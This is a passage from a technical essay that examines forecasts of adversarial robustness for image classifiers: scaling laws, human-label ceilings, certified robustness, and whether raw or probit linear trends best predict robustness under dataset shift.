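Other errors could make the 90.46% figure too high instead. It assumes that people would correctly identify all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, but a few of those may also be unclear. Attacks on a different network might also make other pictures invalid. Gaziv and colleagues found earlier that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so attacks on more robust networks could produce more invalid pictures.

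Despite these weaknesses, the main finding is hard to dismiss, because anyone can look at the published examples and see that some no longer match their labels. Their share is uncertain by at least a few percentage points, so the close match between 90.46% for people and 89.8% for the scaling law may be partly luck.

Attacks during training can produce invalid pictures too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the ordinary ten-step attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training on it teaches the network to label it a horse anyway. They suggest removing such pictures from training, but haven't measured how common these pictures are or whether removing them would help.

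### Attempts to beat 73.71%

Two later models have scored higher under AutoAttack, but only one of the results has held up. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. It raised the 73.71% model's AutoAttack accuracy to 75.28%, the highest score in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. However, RobustBench lists the modified model's best known robust accuracy as 73.10%, slightly below the original model's.

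The lower figure comes from an adaptive attack. The step that suppresses small variations provides little useful gradient information for attacks, so the testers replaced it with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. An earlier network with 71.07% robust accuracy had only 68.94% after the same addition, according to the model list of Croce and colleagues.

If the record model with MeanSparse follows the linear trend, its 73.10% robustness on familiar data should correspond to about 47.0% under dataset shift. The prediction would be about 48.6% if its robustness on familiar data were 75.28%.

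The only remaining result is the 74.97% reached by Wu's large vision transformer. RobustBench doesn't list it, so it has had less outside testing. If it holds up, the gain comes from network design, which a law fitted only to WideResNets doesn't cover.

### A more pessimistic law for compute

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already tried to predict robust accuracy from compute alone. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, with and without a million synthetic pictures. Through the best results at each level of compute, they fitted:

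$$\text{AutoAttack accuracy}=50.86\times C^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to about 61.4%. But electricity use and carbon emissions rise almost in proportion to compute.

This law greatly overestimated how much compute later gains would need. The best of the 320 models reached 60.14%, and under the law, raising that to 73.71% would take about 700 million times as much compute. Even with an exponent of 0.015, about the highest that could round to 0.01, it would take about 800,000 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues' record run reached 73.71% with only about 35 times as much compute as the largest kind of run in the earlier study, by their own compute formula.

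The main reason is probably data. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images, so their extra compute mostly went into larger networks, longer training and stronger attacks. They noticed that accuracy rose much faster with compute when synthetic images were available, and recommended more work on such data.

Their training may also have been less effective than other groups'. They tried to reproduce a model by Gowal's group with a published accuracy of 63.58%, but reached only 59.92% despite checking the code and settings carefully. By their scaling law, closing that gap through compute alone would take almost 400 times as much, so small details of training can evidently matter more than a large increase in scale.

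### Data and guaranteed robustness

Research on guaranteed robustness also suggests that data is the main constraint. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) studies networks whose output never changes by more than their input does, in ℓ2 distance. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by more than √2 times the attack bound, no allowed attack can change the answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. This research usually uses an ℓ2 bound of 36/255, much smaller than the 0.5 in RobustBench, so the percentages aren't comparable with those above.

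In training runs on different fractions of CIFAR-10 with the same total compute, each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Extra compute on a fixed dataset helped much less, and its benefit faded. The networks were large enough for the data they had, since one reached 93% certified accuracy on its training images but only 62% on test images.

The gain per doubling shrinks at larger scales. Adding a million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 is more than four doublings, which at 5 points each would raise 62% to about 84%. The best certified result in the comparison, which also added a million synthetic images, carefully filtered, is 78.1%.

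An artificial example from the same paper shows why robust learning needs so much data. Each input has many large features, each equal to +1 or −1, and one tiny feature that always reveals the right label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature to be right every time. But an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn how the label depends on the large ones. If that dependence is arbitrary, the classifier can only memorize combinations of large features.

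With 1,000 training examples, the construction uses 16 large features, which have 65,536 combinations. The training data covers at most 1.5% of them, so the classifier has to guess on the rest. Prach and Lampert prove that every learning method here averages below 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

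Real pictures aren't arbitrary in this way, so the theorem doesn't show that CIFAR-10 needs exponential amounts of data. But CIFAR-10 does have useful patterns that are too faint for a robust classifier to use. The researchers split the pictures into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each, and removed components 17 to 512. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on what was left, compared with 94% on full pictures. Certified accuracy fell much further, from 62% to 35%.

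### Two theoretical papers from 2026

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric reason to expect slow progress. For each class, they consider the set of all possible pictures that a network assigns to it with over 90% confidence. They then estimate the number of directions in which this set extends:

$$d=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j\lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

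Each λ measures how much the pictures in the set vary in one direction. If they vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. Real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class have a d of about 10. For an ordinary network, the set has a d of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. It therefore fills almost the whole space of pictures, and some member of the wrong class is always close by.

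Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower values of d. The most robust ones, including the 73.71% WideResNet, still had a d of about 250. Most images sampled from their sets look like noise to a person, though a few classes yield recognizable horses, dogs and deer.

The geometric result measures something different from the human study, in which the same WideResNet is within 17 points of people, so the two need not conflict. Robust accuracy covers only small changes to real test pictures, so confidently labeling random noise a cat doesn't lower a network's score. The geometric result suggests that a network could come close to the human limit on CIFAR-10 and still behave very unlike a person on other inputs.

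The evidence that lower d *causes* robustness is weaker, because nobody has trained networks to reduce d and checked whether they became more robust. The 90% threshold may also affect the comparison. Robust networks usually classify real pictures correctly with only 60% to 70% confidence, so the threshold excludes most real pictures for them but not for ordinary networks.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies the "law of robustness", a set of theorems about networks that fit their training data very closely. A network is smooth if small changes to its input never change its output much. According to the theorems, a network needs far more parameters to fit the data this closely and stay smooth than it needs for the fit alone. One version requires many more than n × d parameters for n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, n × d is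 about 150 million.

More and colleagues connect these theorems to the gap between robust performance in training and in testing. For arbitrary data, they show that the lower bound on how sharply the output must change still grows as n to the power 1/d when the loss includes attacks. With 3,072 input values, this factor is about 1.004 for 50,000 pictures and 1.006 for 300 million, so more data barely changes the bound. The theory gives a reason to use large networks but does not predict how accurate they will be.

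### What the ceiling means under dataset shift

A limit on ID robust accuracy also limits robust accuracy under shift for any model on the linear trend. The next table uses the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ trend lines from Li and colleagues to predict robustness under shift at several levels of ID robustness. All figures are in percent.

| Case | ID robust accuracy | Natural shifts | Corruptions | Dataset shift overall |
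|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record WideResNet | 73.7 | 40.9 | 54.1 | 47.5 |
| Unlimited scale, DG pictures | 83.7 | 47.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 |
| Unlimited scale, perfect pictures | 90 | 51.3 | 66.9 | 59.1 |
| Perfect ID robustness | 100 | 57.7 | 74.8 | 66.3 |

If both the scaling law and the linear trend hold, existing methods would reach at most about 59% robustness under dataset shift, not 66%. With images from the best generator in the study, the limit would be about 55%. Even with perfect synthetic images, about 700 million times the compute of the record run would raise robustness under dataset shift from 47.5% to only about 58%.

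The two papers used different attacks, but this changes the result only slightly. Li and colleagues measured robustness with MM5, which usually agrees with AutoAttack to within half a point. The 90% plateau is for the 40-step PGD attack, so the AutoAttack equivalent is about 89%. Using that figure would lower the prediction under shift from 59.1% to about 58.4%. The uncertainty about the plateau is much larger than this difference.

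We also don't know the human limit under shift, because none of these studies had people label attacked pictures with fog or noise. Fog or noise already hides part of the object, so a further change of 8/255 could make more pictures invalid than it does on clear ones. We therefore can't say how much of the gap between 59% and 100% a better classifier could close.

### Whether better methods would change the law

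Supporters of scaling can reply that a scaling law describes one way of training. This law's constants come from WideResNets trained with the TRADES loss, ten-step attacks and images from the generators of 2022 and 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues largely agree, since they call for more efficient algorithms and better architectures. Their results show that better images lower the law's floor, and Wu's transformer suggests that a different architecture can get more robustness from the same data.

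The compute needed for robustness may also grow more slowly than the compute needed to train the models themselves. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), the compute needed to bring the success rate of a strong attack on text classifiers below 10% grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6. A model ten times as large thus needed about four times as much compute for its defense, but ten times as much for its original training. The target was modest and the attack was a stronger version of the one used in training, so this is encouraging mainly for robustness to familiar attacks. When the researchers trained with a weaker attack, no model reached the target.

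Better algorithms could change A, B and the exponents, making 80% or 85% on CIFAR-10 practical. But they can't do much about images that no longer match their labels. Raising the part of the ceiling set by those images requires a different test, in which attacks must leave the object recognizable.

Changing the kind of data could matter more than any of this under dataset shift, but the law can't predict the effect. It measures data quality by FID, which scores images on how closely they resemble CIFAR-10, so a varied collection of photographs, drawings and foggy scenes would count as low-quality data. Yet ΔCLIP's results suggest that this kind of variety is what lifts a model above the linear trend.

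## Whether the predicted upper limit is a sound forecast

The 66% limit for CIFAR-10, and the lower figures that come from combining it with a scaling law, depend on the trend staying linear at levels of ID robustness that no model has reached. A good fit to existing models doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Extrapolating beyond the data

In Li's main table of CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, ID robust accuracy ranges from 43.3% to 70.7%. The predicted limit is for a model with 100% ID robust accuracy. That is 29.3 points above the best model in the table, more than the 27.4 points between the best and the worst.

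If the relationship is straight, this distance matters little. Fitting a line to 19 of the 20 models in that table, leaving out HAT because it collapses under noise, gives a limit of 66.3%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. But that margin covers only the scatter of the models around a straight line, not the possibility that the relationship is curved.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, but argue that the fit includes so many techniques that variants of them should stay roughly within the limit. That expectation is reasonable at 75% ID robust accuracy, only four points beyond the data, but much riskier at 100%.

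### The probit transform

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), the most thorough study of the trend in clean accuracy, plotted accuracy rather than adversarial robustness on both axes. It evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to modern neural networks. Its linear fits had an R² of 0.997 for CIFAR10.2 and 0.996 for ImageNet-V2. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it as little as 1% of the training data moved it along the same line.

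Before fitting these lines, they applied the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1, 97.7% about 2, and 100% infinity. Like the logit, the probit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline on logit axes because those gave the best linear fits. Li's team used raw percentages.

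A line on probit axes has the form:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD})=a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID})$$

If b is positive, the right-hand side goes to infinity as ID accuracy approaches 100%, so OOD accuracy also approaches 100%, however severe the shift.

A line through two models from Li's benchmark predicts that a model with 90% ID robust accuracy would have 66% under dataset shift if the line is drawn on probit axes, but 58% if it is drawn on raw axes. The two models are FBF, the weakest in the main table, with 43.33% ID and 25.35% under shift, and BDM, the strongest, with 70.76% and 44.49%. Their ID scores have probits of −0.17 and 0.55, and their scores under shift have probits of −0.66 and −0.14, so the slope on probit axes is about 0.73. An ID score of 90% has a probit of 1.28, so the line gives −0.14 + 0.73 × (1.28 − 0.55), or about 0.40, which corresponds to 66%.

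Two points can only illustrate the effect, because either kind of line can fit any two points exactly. The next table therefore adds fits to the 19 models. All figures are in percent.

| ID robust accuracy | Raw line, two models | Probit line, two models | Raw line, 19 models | Probit line, 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 47 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| 80 | 51 | 53 | 52 | 54 |
| 90 | 58 | 66 | 59 | 67 |
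| 95 | 61 | 75 | 63 | 76 |
| 99 | 64 | 88 | 66 | 89 |
| 100 | 65 | 100 | 66 | 100 |

The raw line and the probit line both fit the 19 models' scores well, with typical errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. Their forecasts hardly differ at 75% but are 23 points apart at 99%.

The CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models are a slightly better test because their ID scores go up to 85.0%. For the 19 that Li's team lists, the raw line again fits slightly better, with a typical error of 0.5 points compared with 0.6 for the probit line. The four most robust models all fall about half a point below the probit line. This is mild evidence for the raw line, but the gap is small, and several of these models come from the same groups and use similar methods. A fit to all 396 ℓ∞ models and all 239 ℓ2 models would be more informative. Li's team published only raw fits, but their online leaderboard has the scores needed for probit fits.

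People who trust the raw line can also reply that the choice of axes, rather than the data, puts the probit line's endpoint at 100%. If half the shifted pictures showed nothing recognizable, a probit line would still predict perfect accuracy on them. The endpoint of either line is therefore a poor guide. It is more useful to compare the lines at 90%, roughly where Bartoldson's scaling law levels off. There, the choice of axes changes the CIFAR-10 forecast from 59% to 67%.

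The choice between a raw and a probit line matters more on ImageNet. Liu's group trained a ResNet-50 with 32.0% ID robust accuracy and 9.2% under dataset shift, and a Swin-L with 59.8% and 23.6%. At 90% ID robust accuracy, a raw line through these two models gives 39% robust accuracy under dataset shift, and a probit line gives 56%.

### Predictions below zero

For some ImageNet shifts, the raw line predicts negative robust accuracy even for existing models. The published line for fog is 0.12 × ID − 3.55, which is negative for any model with less than about 30% ID robust accuracy. Two of the ImageNet models that Li's team used to check their attack have ID robust accuracies of 25.5% and 26.8%, so the line predicts about −0.5% and −0.3% in fog. The line for ImageNet-A also gives negative values for both models.

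Since accuracy can't be negative, the true relationship must flatten out at the bottom, so it is probably steeper than the fitted line at the top. The 8% limit for fog is therefore probably too low, though it's hard to say by how much. Even a limit three times as high would be a terrible score, which supports the pessimistic view.

A bend doesn't have to follow a probit curve. For ordinary classifiers, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports an R² of 0.998 for a probit line and 0.997 for two straight lines joined at a bend. Curves that fit the data almost equally well can give very different predictions beyond its range.

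### Where the strongest models fall

R² falls for shifts such as fog and CIFAR10-R when the weaker CIFAR-10 models are left out, so Li's team concludes that the models that break the trend are mostly high-performing. The predicted limit would look too low if those models were above the line and too high if they were below it.

The most robust models are not consistently above or below the linear trend. Against the trend for dataset shift as a whole, the four most robust CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models are between 0.5 and 1.0 points below the line. The three most robust ImageNet models are between 0.3 and 0.8 points above it, and the best CIFAR-10 ℓ2 model is up to two points above. The largest known departures are downward, in HAT and the other models that collapse under noise. If the trend generally bent upward, the strongest models should be above the line in all three set-ups.

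R² can also fall even if strong models stray no further from the line. It compares the scatter around the line with the total variation in scores, so it drops when the remaining models are more alike. Suppose a shift has a slope of 0.25, as CIFAR10-R does, and models typically miss the line by one point. If their ID scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 0.86. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, R² is 0.61, although the typical miss is still one point. R² is most sensitive to the spread of ID scores on shifts with shallow slopes.

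Whatever the cause, the line predicts the best models' robustness less precisely for the shifts that most strongly support the pessimistic view, such as fog and artistic renditions.

### Why lines appear at all

Extrapolating the trend would be safer with a theory of why it exists. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory for clean accuracy. Their model has two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and each image is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift multiplies the mean by α, adds an offset in a random direction, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ.

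A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(m/σ), where m = θ·μ/|θ| measures how well its weights line up with the difference between the classes. After the shift, the accuracy is close to Φ(αm/γσ). This gives:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID})$$

The random offset has little effect when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to θ. The error from ignoring the offset shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier's accuracy falls from 84.1% to 75.8%, or from 97.7% to 91.9%.

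Their model has no attacks in it, but it is easy to add one. An attacker who can make ℓ2 changes of up to ε lowers m to m − ε before the shift, and αm to αm − ε after it. Rearranging gives:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD robust})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID robust})-\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\gamma\sigma}$$

The relationship is still linear on probit axes, but when α is below 1 the attack lowers the line. This fits the finding that robust accuracy falls more under shift than clean accuracy does. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the loss also depends on how a classifier spreads its weights over the pixels, so different classifiers would scatter around the line.

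This gives some theoretical support for the probit axes, though only for linear classifiers on artificial data. It doesn't support the 100% endpoint. In this model no classifier's m can exceed the length of μ, so ID and OOD robust accuracy both have ceilings below 100%.

The conditions of the theory matter as much as its result. Miller's group identify three changes that can break the line:

- **The shift depends on the models.** If someone chooses the direction of the offset after seeing the classifiers, the relationship can become highly nonlinear. Ordinary attacks resemble this case, since models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely in robust accuracy.
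- **Extra training data contains information about the shift.** Models trained on such data can lie above the line, which is one way to understand ΔCLIP's results.
- **The shift changes how pixel values vary together.** For ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, R² was 0.44 when the shift added independent noise to every pixel, but 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as real CIFAR-10 pictures.

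Some real shifts show no linear trend. When Miller's group trained networks to detect tumors in tissue images, models with about 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training images scored between 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital.

Li's team measured the trend in robust accuracy directly, so defending the predicted limit doesn't require a theory for every shift. But without a theory that covers adversarially trained networks, we have no independent reason to think the trend continues beyond the data.

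### When the line bends or reverses

The most worrying exceptions involve spurious cues, which often appear with a label in the training data but aren't part of what the label means. Water behind a bird is a spurious cue for "waterbird". *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compared models' accuracy on different subgroups of the same data. On probit axes, the relationship between these accuracies became straight when there were no spurious cues but stayed curved when there were.

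The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite pictures in which the region of the world was a spurious cue for the label. When many training labels were wrong and the networks fit all of them, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The usual positive trend appeared when the labels were correct and, in a weaker form, when training stopped before the networks had memorized the wrong labels.

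Their explanation is that a network memorizes wrong labels by putting small weights on many irrelevant features. These weights do little harm on familiar pictures, but a shift can push many of the features in the wrong direction at once. For a linear classifier that uses k irrelevant features, and a picture it initially places in the positive class, the shift changes the answer with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where:

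$$\Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau g-C/k)^2}{2s^2M^2}$$

The weights on the irrelevant features are between τ and M in size, g is how strongly the shift pushes against them on average, s is the randomness of the shift, and C is the classifier's largest margin. If τ = M = 0.1, g = 0.5, s = 1 and C = 1, the shift overturns the answer at least 71% of the time with 40 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% of the time with 100.

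In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, larger training sets containing wrong labels raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. This is a reason to doubt that scale will be enough, because web captions are often wrong and adversarial training can itself produce pictures that no longer match their labels. However, the effect was strongest in networks that had memorized every wrong label. There is no sign of it in Li's robust models, whose robust accuracy under dataset shift as a whole keeps rising with ID robustness up to the best model.

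### Adversarial training and spurious cues

Adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why with a linear model that predicts a number. An attacker with budget ε can increase the size of the model's error by:

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q$$

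For ℓ2 attacks, q is 2, and the norm is the ordinary length of the weight vector. For ℓ∞ attacks, q is 1, and the norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose a model can put a weight of 1 on a real feature, or split it into 0.5 on that feature and 0.5 on a spurious one that nearly always matches it. For an ℓ2 attack, splitting lowers the relevant norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71, which makes the model more robust as long as the features match. For an ℓ∞ attack, the relevant norm is 1 either way, so splitting doesn't help. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of one third on it alone gives the same output, and the relevant norm for an ℓ∞ attack falls too.

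To test this on real pictures, Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, half against ℓ2 attacks and half against ℓ∞ attacks, with ordinary ResNets. Without an attack, the adversarially trained models' accuracy on artificially corrupted pictures fell roughly in proportion to their accuracy on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet it fell by more. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual settings, which breaks the usual link between object and background, whereas corruption affects both alike.

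Swapping backgrounds gave more direct evidence. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when a picture's background came from a random class instead of the same class. The ResNet-50 trained against the largest ℓ2 attacks lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger gap than the ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The evidence is therefore weaker for ℓ∞ training, which is behind most of Li's results.

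In another experiment, the researchers tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that color became a cue to the class. Strengthening the link between tint and class raised robust accuracy on test pictures with the same link. So some ID robustness can come from cues that won't predict the class after a shift, which may be one reason Li's line for ObjectNet is so shallow.

This doesn't undermine the limit as a forecast for existing methods. If all the models rely on backgrounds to a similar degree, the linear trend already includes the resulting loss of out-of-distribution robustness, and AER can't detect it. A different method might do better if it let models get their robustness from the object alone, because more of that robustness should carry over to new settings.

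The effect also depends on the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers on artificial data with one real feature and one spurious one. They trained a classifier, used it to create adversarial perturbations of the training data, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. When the spurious feature was easier to learn and nearly always matched the label, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lowered accuracy on balanced test data, where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. But ℓ∞ perturbations raised that accuracy when the spurious feature matched the label only moderately often, or when the real feature was easier to learn.

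Training with a fresh attack at every step gave similar results. Since the experiments used only two features, we can't tell which case describes ImageNet. But they make it unsafe to assume that adversarial training always increases reliance on spurious cues, or that its effect on the trend will stay the same as the data changes.

### What people could achieve

A limit of 66% would be disappointing if people could label 90% of the same pictures correctly, but much less so if they could label only 70%. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of human accuracy on pictures that are both shifted and attacked. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares people and models on distorted pictures, but the distortions were not designed to fool either. They included low contrast and filtering that removes fine or coarse detail, each at many levels. Human accuracy fell as the distortion grew,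 and the models were usually more accurate than people on mildly distorted pictures.

For some shifts, we can reasonably guess what is achievable. Miller et al. note that people do about equally well on CIFAR-10 and on new collections made in the same way. Attacks should therefore lower people's accuracy about as much on CIFAR10.2 as on CIFAR-10, where estimated human accuracy was about 90%. The raw line's limit for CIFAR10.2 is 79%, so there is probably a real gap between that limit and what people can do. For heavy fog or tiny paintings, nobody knows what is achievable.

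Researchers could show people the same shifted pictures with and without an attack. Their accuracy on the unattacked versions would show how much of the difficulty comes from the shift alone. Without this baseline, critics of the predicted limit can argue that it partly reflects pictures that even people can't label correctly, and its defenders can argue that a probit line predicts accuracy that even people couldn't reach.

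### An experiment to separate the two curves

Testing one more strong model would not show whether the raw or the probit line is the better forecast for CIFAR-10. At 75% ID robustness, the two lines are only about one point apart, and models typically deviate from either line by nearly that much. Distinguishing between them requires models with ID robustness of 85% or more.

Testing against weaker attacks would produce higher robust accuracies. Against changes of 2/255 instead of 8/255, the best existing models should score much closer to their clean accuracy, which is about 93% for BDM. Training on only two or three easily distinguished classes could raise scores further. Researchers could fill in the lower part of the range with little extra computation by saving copies of each network during training. Miller et al. found that such copies follow the same line as finished models in clean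 accuracy, but researchers would have to check whether this holds for robust accuracy.

The researchers would then fit a raw line and a probit line to the models below 70%, separately for each shift, and publish both sets of predictions before testing the models above 85%. Separate fits matter because an average of several probit curves is not itself a probit curve. They should also fit a third curve with an adjustable ceiling:

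$$\text{OOD}=c\,\Phi\bigl(a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID})\bigr)$$

Here c is the highest OOD robust accuracy the curve can reach. If c were close to 100% on pictures that people can still recognize, the published limits would be largely due to the use of raw axes. If the strongest models instead stayed on the raw line up to 90% or 95%, the case for a low limit would be much stronger.

All the models compared should train on the same kind of images, because a web-trained model's exposure to images like the shifted ones could look like a bend in the curve. The result would strictly apply only to the weaker attacks or simpler tasks in the experiment, but it would test the extrapolation the forecast depends on, from moderately robust models to nearly perfect ones.
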